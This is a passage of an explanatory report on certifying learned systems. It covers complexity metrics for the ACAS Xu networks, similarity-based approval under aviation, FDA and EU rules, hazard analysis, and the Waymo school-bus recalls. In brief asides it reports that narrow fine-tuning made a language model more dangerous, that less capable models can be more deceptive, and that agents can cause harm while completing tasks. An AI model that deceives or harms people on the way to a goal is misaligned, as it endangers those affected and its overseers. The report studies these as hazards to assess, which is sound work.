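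These limits are very uncertain, as the team stresses. The review speeds come from one author's timed reading of two short safety arguments and from typical speeds for inspecting code. The limits would also double if the FAA hired twice as many reviewers. Different people who applied the formula got similar results, but it can miss large differences in difficulty. Two designs for a motor that controls engine thrust scored 17 and 16, although the team judged that the first needed two or three times as much review.

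Sheard and colleagues did not apply their formula to neural networks, so the calculation that follows is only an illustration. The result depends on what counts as a component, because the formula ignores whatever happens inside one. Suppose an ACAS Xu network is a single component with one recipient and four failures: no output, a needless turn, a missed turn and a turn in the wrong direction. Its score is then 4. Now suppose that every hidden unit is a component with one failure. Each of the 250 units in the first five hidden layers can affect 50 others, and each of the 50 units in the last hidden layer can affect five outputs:

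250 × 50 + 50 × 5 = 12,750

Treating the 45 networks as 45 modes gives a score of 573,750. The same technology is trivially simple, borderline, or 27 times over the higher limit, depending on how detailed the description is. The team acknowledges that more detailed descriptions produce higher scores and leaves the problem to future research.

A more basic problem with counting hidden units is that, apart from a hardware fault, it is unclear what it would mean for one to fail. A hydraulic pump fails when it doesn't do what it was designed to do, but no requirement specifies what a particular hidden unit should compute. Reviewers also might not need 12,750 separate arguments, because the team allows them to count several error paths as one if a single argument covers them. A mathematical proof about the whole network could be such an argument.

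None of these scores depends on the values of the weights. The figure of 12,750 is the number of connections that leave the hidden units. An ACAS Xu network with every weight set to zero would have the same score, although it would give the same advisory in every encounter. The real networks also behave differently from one another, despite their shared architecture. *Reluplex* reports a property that held for one network and failed for 35 others, though engineers later judged those failures acceptable.

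A reviewer could refine the count by leaving out connections whose weight is zero, but a network might then count as simpler because of deletions that made it less accurate. After Julian and colleagues deleted 60% of their large network's connections, it disagreed with the table twice as often. Deleting the same share from a small network would reduce its score to 5,100, below the lower limit.

### Measures that depend on the weights

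Some mathematical measures of simplicity change when the weights change. These measures are better indicators of how hard a network is to check than of whether it is safe.

One is sensitivity, the amount by which an output can change when the inputs change slightly. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA includes it among the characteristics for which it expects makers of learned systems to set requirements. A sensitivity bound is a number L such that, for any two inputs x and x′,

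|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × (the largest difference between x and x′ in any single input)

With such a bound, a finite number of tests can cover all the inputs between them. Suppose a network has five inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. If L is 10, a grid of 100,000 tests spaced 0.1 apart is enough to know every score to within 0.5. If L is 100, the same guarantee takes 10 billion tests, which would run in ten seconds at a billion tests per second. If L is 1,000, the tests would take about 12 days at that rate. A network with few inputs and low sensitivity could therefore come close to meeting the hardware definition of simple.

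A good value of L is hard to find. The easy method is to multiply together the most that each layer can magnify a change, but the result is usually far too high. If each of the seven sets of weights in an ACAS Xu network could at most double a change, this method would give 128, even if the whole network never more than doubled one. Also, the guarantee applies to the scores, while the aircraft acts on whichever advisory scores best. With tests spaced as above, the same advisory is sure to stay best between them only where it leads by more than 1. Julian and colleagues found that the best and second-best scores were often close.

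Low sensitivity can be dangerous. The score of neuron A, the safe braking neuron, rises by 3 for every extra metre per second of speed. Neuron B brakes too late at high speed because its score rises by only 1.

Another measure is the number of linear regions. A network whose units replace negative values with zero consists of many simple formulas, each about as easy to read as a braking neuron's. Which formula applies depends on which units are active, and the inputs that share a formula form a region. The "exclusive or" network has three regions, in which the inputs add up to less than 0, between 0 and 1, or more than 1. The first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network alone can divide its inputs into as many as 2,369,936 regions, and later layers can divide them further. Nobody could read that many formulas. The count is also a poor guide to what the network does, because changing one weight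 to turn "exclusive or" into "or" leaves the count at three.

A network's description length is the size of the shortest file that would reproduce its behaviour. No general procedure can find that file, but any file that works sets an upper limit on the description length. By this measure, the large network, at 2.4 megabytes, is a far simpler version of ACAS Xu than the table, which takes up more than 2 gigabytes. The network is also much harder to check, because it saves space by using each weight in many situations, so engineers cannot check it one piece at a time.

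### Models that people can read

A maker could avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a model that people can read, such as a short formula or a decision tree. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) recommends such models as a way to keep a hazard out of the design. Complex models can learn accidental quirks of their training data and then fail when conditions change. People can notice such quirks in a readable model and remove them. Varshney accepts that the readable model may be less accurate on data like the training data, but argues that it is safer because people know more about how it will behave on other data.

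Julian and colleagues tried to reproduce the ACAS Xu table with a linear formula and with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of comparisons, such as whether the distance is below some threshold.

| Version | Size | Disagreement with the table's advisories | Can people read it? | Can a computer check every case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Over 2 GB | None | One entry at a time | Yes |
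| Linear formula | A few dozen numbers | Not reported, but its scores were very inaccurate | Yes | Yes |
| Decision trees | Up to 100 MB | Over 6% | One decision at a time | Yes |
| Large neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.02% | No | Not at full precision |

The linear formula's typical error was about as large as the spread of the scores, so it was hardly better than always guessing the average. The trees did better, but their outputs still differed from the table about three times as often as the network's did. A 100-megabyte tree is too large to read in full, since it probably has millions of branching points, though a reviewer could follow any single decision from start to finish.

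The main objection to readable models is that lost performance can itself be a hazard. A less accurate collision-avoidance system may cause collisions. Varshney replies that accuracy on familiar data makes complex models look better than they are. This seems persuasive for medical records, which are full of accidental patterns, but less so for ACAS Xu, whose training data is a complete table that engineers calculated. The maker could also keep that system simple by paying for certified hardware with more memory and using the table instead of a network. Language models have no such alternative, because nobody has built a readable model that writes text or code nearly as well.

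### Systems that are complex inside but fail in few ways

The FAA's circular on system design also gives makers an argument for setting internal complexity aside. It says the complexity of software and hardware need not be the dominant factor, because the possible malfunctions of a very complex design may be easy to predict. Its example is a predictive windshear system, which warns pilots of sudden changes in the wind ahead. The software may be complex, but the system's possible malfunctions are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict windshear.

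The argument works for some neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small one from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. It can make a poor suggestion or none, and the pilot makes the decision either way. ACAS Xu is a more serious case, but it has only five advisories, so at any moment it can give a wrong advisory in place of the right one in 5 × 4 = 20 ways. Engineers can work out the consequences of each error without looking at the weights.

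The windshear argument can shorten the search for hazards, but it provides no evidence of how often each mistake will happen. A missed turn could destroy two aircraft, so the maker would still have to show that one is extremely improbable, and that probability depends on the network's weights.

A short list of outputs can also hide hazards that develop over time. ACAS Xu chooses one of five advisories every second, so a one-minute encounter has 5⁶⁰, or about 10⁴², possible sequences. The system may reverse a turn halfway through, or announce that the aircraft is clear of conflict and then resume the alert, even though each advisory might look reasonable on its own. Julian and colleagues report that the existing table interrupted its alerts in this way so often that its scores had to change.

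The windshear argument fails for open-ended text. If a language model chooses each word fragment from 50,000 options, it can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 fragments, more than the 10³⁶⁰ that Redman and colleagues give for the search space of the board game Go. A certifier could still group the failures under headings such as "false statement", "harmful advice" and "unwanted action", but a heading is useful only if the failures under it are about equally serious. A false windshear alert usually leads to an abandoned landing, whereas an unwanted action by a model that controls a computer could range from renaming a file to deleting a hospital's records. To grade that heading, the certifier would have to search through everything it might include, which the windshear argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

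A maker can sometimes recover the argument from simplicity by restricting what the model can output. For example, a language model that reads aircraft maintenance reports might be able to answer only "routine" or "refer to an engineer". However large the model is, it can make only two kinds of error, and the maker can grade the serious one, a missed defect. This no longer holds if the model also writes an explanation that the engineer acts on, because its output is then open-ended. Similar reasoning applies to placing a simple monitor between a complex component and the controls.

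## When a trained model counts as a conventional design

A network that is too complex to count as simple may still qualify for a lighter assessment if it closely resembles designs that certifiers have already approved. Engineers first have to decide which features of trained models to compare, whereas they already know this for pumps and valves.

### The three parts of the definition

The FAA considers a system conventional only if its function, technological means and intended use are the same as, or closely similar to, those of approved systems in common use. Neither a popular product that no authority has approved nor an approved one that is rarely flown can serve as the comparison.

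A model fails the comparison if any part does not match. The ACAS Xu networks perform the same function as the original table, for the same aircraft, but they calculate the scores that the table stores. They are therefore not conventional by comparison with the table, however closely they copy it. A change of use can also make a model fail. If an authority has approved a runway-detection network for daylight landings at large airports, using it at night on a small airfield is a new case, even if its weights are unchanged.

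ASTM's *Simplified Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft* (2024) is a standard mainly for light aeroplanes with conventional systems. To deal with a hazardous failure condition, the maker can show that every route to it takes at least two independent failures, or instead argue that the design is similar to an approved one that has already met the same probability target. ASTM's examples of attributes to compare go well beyond hardware and include installation, operational uses, environmental stresses and relationships with other systems.

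### The stricter rule for complex systems

For hazardous and catastrophic conditions in a complex system, the FAA wants the maker to establish "rigorously" that the new design is similar to an earlier one, the baseline, and that the baseline itself complies. The maker therefore typically needs all of the baseline's type design data, the documents that define exactly what the authority approved.

For a neural network, those data would have to include the weights. A company that can use a rival's model only through an online service has no access to its weights. The rule therefore favours makers who compare a new model with one of their own. Downloadable models are only a partial exception, because their developers often keep the training data private.

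Even complete data may not be enough. An engineer who compares two drawings of a valve can usually say what a thicker seal will do. But nearly all the weights of two separately trained ACAS Xu networks will differ, and no single difference will have an obvious meaning. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) concludes that engineers cannot trace the effects of retraining well enough to recheck only the affected parts, so they have to revalidate the whole system each time.

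### What counts as the technology of a trained model

The definition does not specify what counts as the "technological means" of a learned system. There are four obvious candidates, and which models count as alike depends on which one is used.

| Reading | What would count as similar | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Any network with the same layers and wiring | Treats the safe and unsafe braking neurons as alike |
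| Training data | Any model that learned from the same examples | Ignores size and training method, which also affect behaviour |
| Training procedure | Any model made with the same data, code and settings | Copies with different random seeds can have different weaknesses |
| Weights | Only an exact copy | Excludes every retrained version, and some networks that behave identically |

The last difficulty is easy to demonstrate with the "exclusive or" network. Double all the numbers that feed its first hidden unit, and halve the number that multiplies the unit's output:

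h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = ½h₁ − 2h₂

The weights have changed, but the network gives the same output as before for every possible input, so different weights don't guarantee different calculations.

The phrase "relevant attributes" in the rule for complex systems suggests which attributes to compare. An attribute is relevant if changing it could change a hazard, which is true of all four candidates. A maker should therefore compare all four and show that any remaining differences are harmless. An exact copy of the weights passes easily if the installation and use also match. Any other version needs evidence about its behaviour.

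### Why a shared architecture is not enough

The case against relying on architecture has three premises:

1. Evidence about an approved system applies to a new one only if the two are alike in every attribute that affects the hazard in question.
2. In a trained network, many hazards depend on the weights.
3. Two networks with the same architecture can have different weights and, as a result, different hazards.

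It follows that a shared architecture does not by itself allow a maker to reuse the evidence.

The first premise restates the aviation rule for complex systems. It may be too strict for minor failure conditions, where a rough resemblance could be enough. The second premise has exceptions, because the design of the surrounding system rules out some hazards whatever the weights are. The conclusion therefore covers only hazards that the weights can affect. The braking neurons alone prove the third premise, and the experiments with random seeds show that it also holds for large networks.

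A maker could reply that nobody relies on architecture alone. A retrained model usually shares its predecessor's data and training method, which also make the two behave more alike. The image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained, for example, were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs. On this view, a certifier could approve the training process and accept each retrained copy as a typical product, as with valves from one production line.

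The comparison is a good one, but it shows how much evidence the maker would need. Factories know how much their valves vary because they measure many of them. Suppose a maker trains 50 copies of a network and finds that none has a certain dangerous weakness. If a share q of all such copies had it, the probability of finding none in 50 would be

(1 − q)⁵⁰

This is still 5% when q is 0.058, so the trial cannot rule out with 95% confidence that one copy in 17 has the weakness. Few developers could afford to train even 50 copies of a large language model. The copies also need the right tests, because ordinary tests can miss the differences between them. Auditors can therefore use shared data and methods to predict average performance, but they still need to search for rare, serious failures.

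### Measuring how similar two versions are

A maker can also run the old and new versions on the same inputs and count how often they disagree. Let p be the share of situations in which the approved version makes a dangerous mistake, and d the share in which the two versions give different outputs. The new version can make a dangerous mistake only where the old one also does or where the two disagree, so its own share, p′, has a limit:

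p′ ≤ p + d

If p is 0.1% and d is 0.05%, the new version makes dangerous mistakes in at most 0.15% of situations. The maker can count disagreements without knowing the right answers, so it can use large amounts of recorded data that no expert has labelled.

The limit is reliable only if the data represent the conditions of use. It is also too weak for the most serious failures. To keep a catastrophic condition near one in a billion per flight hour, the maker would have to show that the versions almost never disagree, which no practical number of recordings could establish.

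If a new version disagrees widely with the old one, it needs its own safety assessment, because its safety doesn't follow from the old version's. The new version isn't necessarily worse. The large ACAS Xu network, for example, had fewer near-collisions in simulation than the table it sometimes contradicted.

### Substantial equivalence in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on similarity much more than the aviation authority does. Most medical devices that use machine learning reach the American market under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market.

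The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technological characteristics may differ only if they raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A neural network can therefore qualify by comparison with software that follows handwritten rules, although the aviation definition would count the neural network as a change of technological means.

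The treatment of the baseline also differs. A predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, which had its own predicate. If each device in such a chain differs slightly from the one before, the tenth may have little in common with the first, even though every comparison was reasonable.

*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (Muehlematter et al., 2023) traced these chains for AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of these devices descended directly from a device without machine learning. In radiology, the software's task often changed along the chain. The study identified this as a safety concern, but found only a few recalls that might have involved the learned components.

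More recent recall data are less reassuring. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation. These findings suggest that equivalence on paper is a poor substitute for testing a device on patients. But faulty comparisons may not have caused the recalls, since a device can fail for reasons unrelated to its learned component.

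### Approving changes in advance

A maker normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining could easily do so, so a maker who updated a network every few months would constantly be filing submissions. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device.

In guidance from 2024, the agency asks for three things in a plan:

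- a description of the intended changes;
- a protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The maker can release a retrained version without another submission if it falls within the plan, passes the tests and keeps the device's intended use. The law also limits drift between generations by allowing only the version that the FDA originally cleared, not one changed later under the plan, to serve as a predicate for other devices.

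In effect, the agency approves a procedure with pass marks as well as a particular set of weights. This is close to the production-line argument, except that every new version is tested. But the tests can catch only weaknesses their designers thought to look for. A plan that measured a network's overall accuracy, for example, could miss a new weakness on images from one type of scanner.

### The European test for language models

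The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable language models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet them. Developers who sign the Code assess each model for four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and look for others.

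A large company may have many models to assess. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code, the chairs of the drafting groups wrote that they expected the duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. But they also cited estimates that hundreds of models would soon exceed 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Code therefore has a lighter procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than another. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains the Claude models Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time. The company could show that Opus, the largest, is safe and apply similar safeguards to the others.

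The developer first needs a "safe reference model". Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for one:

- It was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has the report.
- The developer has enough information about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

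The new model then has to meet three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks. The developer may disregard negligible differences, and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference, including in architecture, tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is higher.

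The comparison covers one version of each model and one risk at a time. A developer who is uncertain about the scores or the reference model has to allow a wide safety margin.

If a model passes for a given risk, its developer doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk or have to offer independent researchers free access to study it after release. If the model passes for every identified risk, the developer also doesn't have to update the model's report every six months. The developer must still assess the model before release and justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

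### Strengths and weaknesses of the European test

Like the aviation rule, the Code requires detailed knowledge of the baseline. If the baseline is another company's model, the developer must have all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Samwald and colleagues assume that developers have enough visibility into their own models. This assumption is generous, because a company can own a model's weights without understanding what they do.

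The Code is also more lenient about the baseline's safety. A model that was on sale before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having passed the full assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. This is closer to the medical rule on predicates than to the aviation rule. It is unclear whether a model that used the exemptions can later become a reference itself. If it can, minor gains could add up over a series of models, as changes can along a chain of medical devices.

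The benchmark condition works best for risks that depend on ability. If a model knows less about chemistry than its reference model, it will probably be less useful to someone who wants to make a nerve agent. The condition works less well for harmful tendencies, because a less capable model can be more deceptive. Fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o much more dangerous in conversation without making it better at anything. The third condition covers differences in tendencies, but only those that the developer knows about or could reasonably suspect. A developer who ran only the light-weight benchmarks might never find the others.

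One provision sensibly makes a serious incident with one model a reason to reconsider whether the risks of similar models are still acceptable. If a reference model is involved in a major cyberattack, for example, the developer can't treat that as irrelevant to the models whose approval relied on their similarity to it.

### How developers argued from similarity in 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* describes a group of signatories, chaired by the Office, that is meant to make interpretation of the Code more consistent. But outsiders have little chance to see how companies use the similarity test, because developers send their justification to the AI Office and don't have to publish a summary of the model's report if the model passes.

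The clearest public example of this reasoning is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, a July 2026 model card that doesn't mention the Code. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model that Google developed from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. To assess the most serious risks, Google compared it with a different, more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not reached any of its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Google found no material improvement over Pro in the relevant areas and concluded that the new model was also unlikely to reach a threshold.

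The choice of baseline made a large difference. Compared with its direct predecessor, the new model had improved sharply:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks (SWE-Bench Pro) | 38.3% | 54.2% |
| Work in a command line (Terminal-bench 2.1) | 31.0% | 54.0% |
| Machine learning engineering (MLE-Bench) | 22.0% | 39.2% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 54.3% | 74.0% |

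The model would have had trouble meeting the Code's benchmark condition if the older Flash-Lite had been the reference. Comparing it with Pro is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, because what matters is whether the new model can do anything dangerous that an assessed model could not. But the card gives no benchmark scores for Pro, so readers can't check the comparison.

Google DeepMind used the older Flash-Lite as the baseline for everyday safety. In automated tests, violations of its content policies fell by about 8 percentage points for text, while unjustified refusals rose by about 5 points. These tests cover what the model writes in answer to a prompt, so they are weaker evidence about how it behaves when it operates a computer, where its abilities had grown most.

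Developers have also cited a model's place in their product range to explain why they published less about its safety. According to Fortune, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a safety report because it was "not a frontier model", although the company advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o. A new model can be weaker than the developer's best model but stronger than the one it replaces, so a claim of similarity means little unless the developer specifies the baseline and the risk being compared.

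Families of models raise the same issue. In a disclosure document, Google (2026) groups Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash and several others, including models for images and live conversation, as "the Gemini 3 Pro family" because they all derive from Gemini 3 Pro. Common descent is a good reason to expect some shared weaknesses, but the newest model may still have a weakness that wasn't found in any of the older ones.

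### Three new versions of one approved model

Suppose an authority has approved a network to flag collapsed lungs on chest X-rays of adults taken with two makes of scanner. In a test on 1,000 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, the network missed 40. The network's maker now wants to release three new versions.

Engineers compress the network by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, without further training. On the same 1,000 X-rays, the compressed network gives a different answer for 5. It must therefore miss between 35 and 45, depending on whether the changes corrected old mistakes or introduced new ones. This is the strongest of the three similarity arguments. The maker still has to repeat the comparison on healthy lungs, look closely at borderline images, where rounding is most likely to change the answer, and test the network on the processor that will run it. If the network is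 being compressed for use on portable bedside scanners, the installation and perhaps the images have changed too, and the maker needs new evidence for both.

If the maker fine-tunes the approved network on 5,000 X-rays from a third make of scanner, it has to show that the new version works on that scanner. It also has to repeat the tests for the two original makes, because fine-tuning alters weights that the network uses for every image. The review of the original training data remains valid, but someone has to check the 5,000 new X-rays.

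**Retrained.** The maker trains the same architecture again from random weights, using the original data plus another year of X-rays. The new version also misses 40 collapsed lungs, but it disagrees with the approved one on 60 images. It must have caught 30 cases that the old version missed and missed 30 that the old version caught. The 30 newly missed patients might all have small collapses, or all come from the same hospital. The equal totals don't show this, so the maker has to repeat the whole performance assessment, including the results for each group of patients.

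| Version | What the maker can reuse | What the maker must show again |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Hazard list, review of training data and, if disagreements are rare, much of the performance evidence | Agreement with the approved version, borderline cases, operation on the new processor |
| Fine-tuned | Hazard list, review of the original data, test methods | Quality of the added data, performance on the new scanner and on both old ones |
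| Retrained | Hazard list, test methods, safeguards outside the network | Quality of the added data and all performance results, broken down by type of patient and scanner |

In the United States, a change control plan could cover all three versions if the FDA had approved the changes and tests in advance. A version for children would probably fall outside the plan because it would be a new intended use.

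Fine-tuning a general-purpose language model may need the widest checks, since narrow training can change behaviour on unrelated subjects. Under the Code, the developer has to repeat the full assessment before releasing the model if further training materially changes its capabilities or tendencies. A compressed language model would usually meet the benchmark condition, because compression seldom improves scores. But rounding the weights could make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, so the developer has to test its refusals again.

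The developer also has to record which version each test result belongs to. An online service can keep the same name while the company changes the weights, the standing instructions or the filters around the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists seven Gemini model cards published or updated between 26 August and 5 November 2026. A digital fingerprint of the weights file, stored with the test results and the settings, would let a certifier confirm that the model in service is the one that passed.

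## What experience can say about the hazards of a learned system

Certifiers accept a lighter analysis of familiar systems because long use has shown how they go wrong. A trained model can be treated the same way only if someone turns experience with it into a list of hazards and that experience applies to the version now in service. Aviation has a well-documented procedure for making such a list.

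### How a hazard gets on the list

A functional hazard assessment starts from what a system is for. Engineers define the system, its functions and its connections to other systems. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped or went wrong without stopping. The FAA lets them answer from service experience, engineering and operational judgement, or top-down reasoning from the function.

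*The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, by Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén, describes a proposed "Smart Eye" to aid landing in haze, when pilots rely on infrared or radar images. Neural networks would find the runway's lights, surfaces and markers, compare them with a stored description of the airport, and report to the pilot what they had found and where. An assessment of this system might begin as follows, though the classes are only illustrative.

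| What goes wrong | Effect | Possible class |
|---|---|---|
| No output, and the pilot knows it | The pilot abandons the approach | Minor |
| Misses lights that are there | The pilot abandons the approach needlessly | Minor |
| Reports lights that are not there | The pilot may descend with no runway ahead | Catastrophic |
| Puts the lights in the wrong place | The pilot may line up beside the runway | Catastrophic |

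Engineers choose a class by considering the effects on the airplane, the crew, the passengers and people on the ground, along with anything that lessens or worsens them. A pilot's ability to spot the mistake in time would be a reason to lower the class, but it is hard to rely on in thick haze close to the ground.

The engineers then look at functions in combination, because losing two at once can be worse than losing either alone. If the same computer also warned of obstacles on the runway, for example, one fault could remove both protections. The engineers start the assessment while the design can still change, and update it as the design develops.

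### Looking down from functions and up from parts

The table would have the same four rows if the landing aid used handwritten rules instead of a neural network. The FAA similarly says that the failure conditions engineers find by considering the functions of the whole airplane are "not dependent" on how the systems carry out those functions or on the systems' architectures. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same reasoning to learned systems. Hazard analysis already treats a control system as a black box, so engineers can use the usual methods to decide how safe a learned one has to be.

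Much of an older device's hazard list can therefore apply to a narrow learned component that replaces it. Forsberg and colleagues expect new technology to bring new failure conditions through unfamiliar behaviour, so the list may still need additions. For example, a network might find the runway lights in one video frame, lose them in the next and then find them again. An engineer used to older sensors might not think to ask about intermittent output, but the method can handle the question once somebody asks, because it is still about the function.

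The FAA also wants engineers to examine how each system carries out its functions. They do this with failure mode and effects analysis, which works upwards from the parts. A hydraulic valve can stick open, stick closed or leak. Engineers know these failure modes from physics and from thousands of earlier valves, and they often know roughly how frequent each one is.

This works for the camera and the processor in the landing aid, but not for the weights, because a hidden unit has no requirement of its own to fail. Modern microchips already cause a milder version of this problem. The FAA accepts that an exhaustive part-by-part analysis of them is impractical and lets engineers analyse blocks by function instead. To make up for the lost detail, engineers can:

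- assume that every failure of the block leads to the bad outcome;
- choose the surrounding architecture carefully;
- use lessons from experience with similar technology.

With a neural network, the first option means treating every mistake as a potential crash, so the maker would need an extremely low error rate. The second puts the protection outside the network. The third requires experience that a new kind of component lacks.

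Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, proposes a replacement that keeps the form of the analysis but changes what counts as a failure mode. Instead of broken parts, engineers list a model's "insufficiencies", meaning weaknesses that certain inputs expose. For a landing aid that confuses glare with the edge of a runway, the analysis could run like this:

1. The cause is a shortage of wet runways in the training images.
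2. The insufficiency is that the network mistakes bright reflections for the runway's edge.
3. The trigger is standing water in low sun.
4. The wrong output becomes dangerous if later checks, such as a comparison with the stored map, fail to catch it.

Engineers can then ask which measures would remove the cause and which would catch the error during operation. This improves on analysing hidden units one by one, but it only organises weaknesses that somebody has already suspected or found. Burton also designed the method mainly for models trained on labelled examples to do a specified task.

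### Type A and type B elements

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has a formal test of whether engineers know a piece of hardware well enough. An element is type A if it meets three conditions:

- the failure modes of all its components are well defined;
- engineers can completely determine how it behaves when it has a fault;
- there are enough dependable failure data, typically from the field, to support the failure rates its maker claims.

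An element that misses any of these is type B. Relays and simple switches are usually type A, and microprocessors are type B.

Whether an element is type A or type B affects the integrity level its maker can claim. Suppose an element has no backup, and 70% of its failures are either harmless or caught by its own checks. It can support a safety function up to level 2 if it is type A, but only up to level 1 if it is type B. To reach level 2 with a type B element, the maker would have to add a backup or raise the 70% to at least 90%.

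The processor that runs a neural network is type B even before training. The weights are harder to classify, because the classification covers hardware and the standard deals with software mistakes separately. If engineers applied the three conditions to a network anyway, even a narrow one such as the landing aid would clearly be type B. It would have a short list of wrong outputs but no well-defined internal failure modes. Nobody could completely determine how it behaves on inputs that expose a weakness, and a new network would have no field data.

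Even the stricter limits for type B would be hard to apply to a network. They depend on the share of failures that are harmless or detected. Engineers can estimate that share for a chip from its components and self-tests, but for a network they would have to know how often it makes dangerous mistakes that go undetected.

Braband and Schäbe suggest treating a network's mistakes statistically and counting them toward the rate of dangerous random failures that IEC 61508 allows. The standard advises against artificial intelligence at safety integrity levels 2 to 4, but they read this as applying to systems that reconfigure themselves after a fault, not to learned models used for control. Their proposal makes sense if the inputs in service resemble those used to measure the error rate. If conditions change, mistakes may come in clusters, which a random failure rate doesn't describe.

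### Models with no fixed list of functions

Engineers begin the assessment by listing what the system is for, which is difficult for a general-purpose language model. The same model may draft letters, write software, answer medical questions and operate a web browser, and its users invent new tasks every day.

The number of combinations to check for danger also grows quickly as a system gains functions. Three functions make 3 pairs, 10 make 45, and 50 make 1,225. Larger groups add more combinations.

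The questions about each function may not fit a learned system either. Asking what happens if a function is lost or malfunctions assumes that harm comes from doing the job badly. An agent, meaning a model that takes actions on a computer, can finish its task and do harm on the way. An engineer who listed only "fails to complete the task" and "gives a wrong answer" would have missed that harm.

One remedy is to assess a particular use. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise discharge letters can list what happens if a summary omits an allergy or invents a diagnosis, and most of the top-down method works again. Another remedy is to start from harms, as the European Code of Practice does with its four named risks. Developers can learn from a list of harms which outcomes matter, but it helps them much less in working out which ordinary tasks might lead to those outcomes.

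### Waymo and the school buses

Driving is a narrower task than general conversation. The system used by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, had passed 100 million miles of driving by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. That September, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting children off, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side.

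The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident, which NHTSA learned about from the media. The agency thought there had very likely been earlier ones, given how far the cars drove.

Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. It had been there for some time without causing this problem. A software release dated 20 August then changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was blocking the bus, and moved off to get out of the way. (Developers often use neural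 networks for such predictions, though the recall report doesn't describe Waymo's method.)

Anyone starting from the system's functions would have listed "does not stay stopped for a school bus" as a hazard. All 50 states require drivers to stop, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Use revealed an unexpected way for the hazard to occur, in which a courtesy feature and a new prediction method, each sensible alone, together led the robotaxis to break the rule.

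Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. The company updated the cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

In another incident, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final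 report to take one to two years.

The failure condition in Austin was the same as before, but this time a person's wrong answer contributed to it. Correcting the priority-vehicle feature could not have prevented that wrong answer. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. In *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times quotes Waymo's reply that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

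### Agents that went outside their tests

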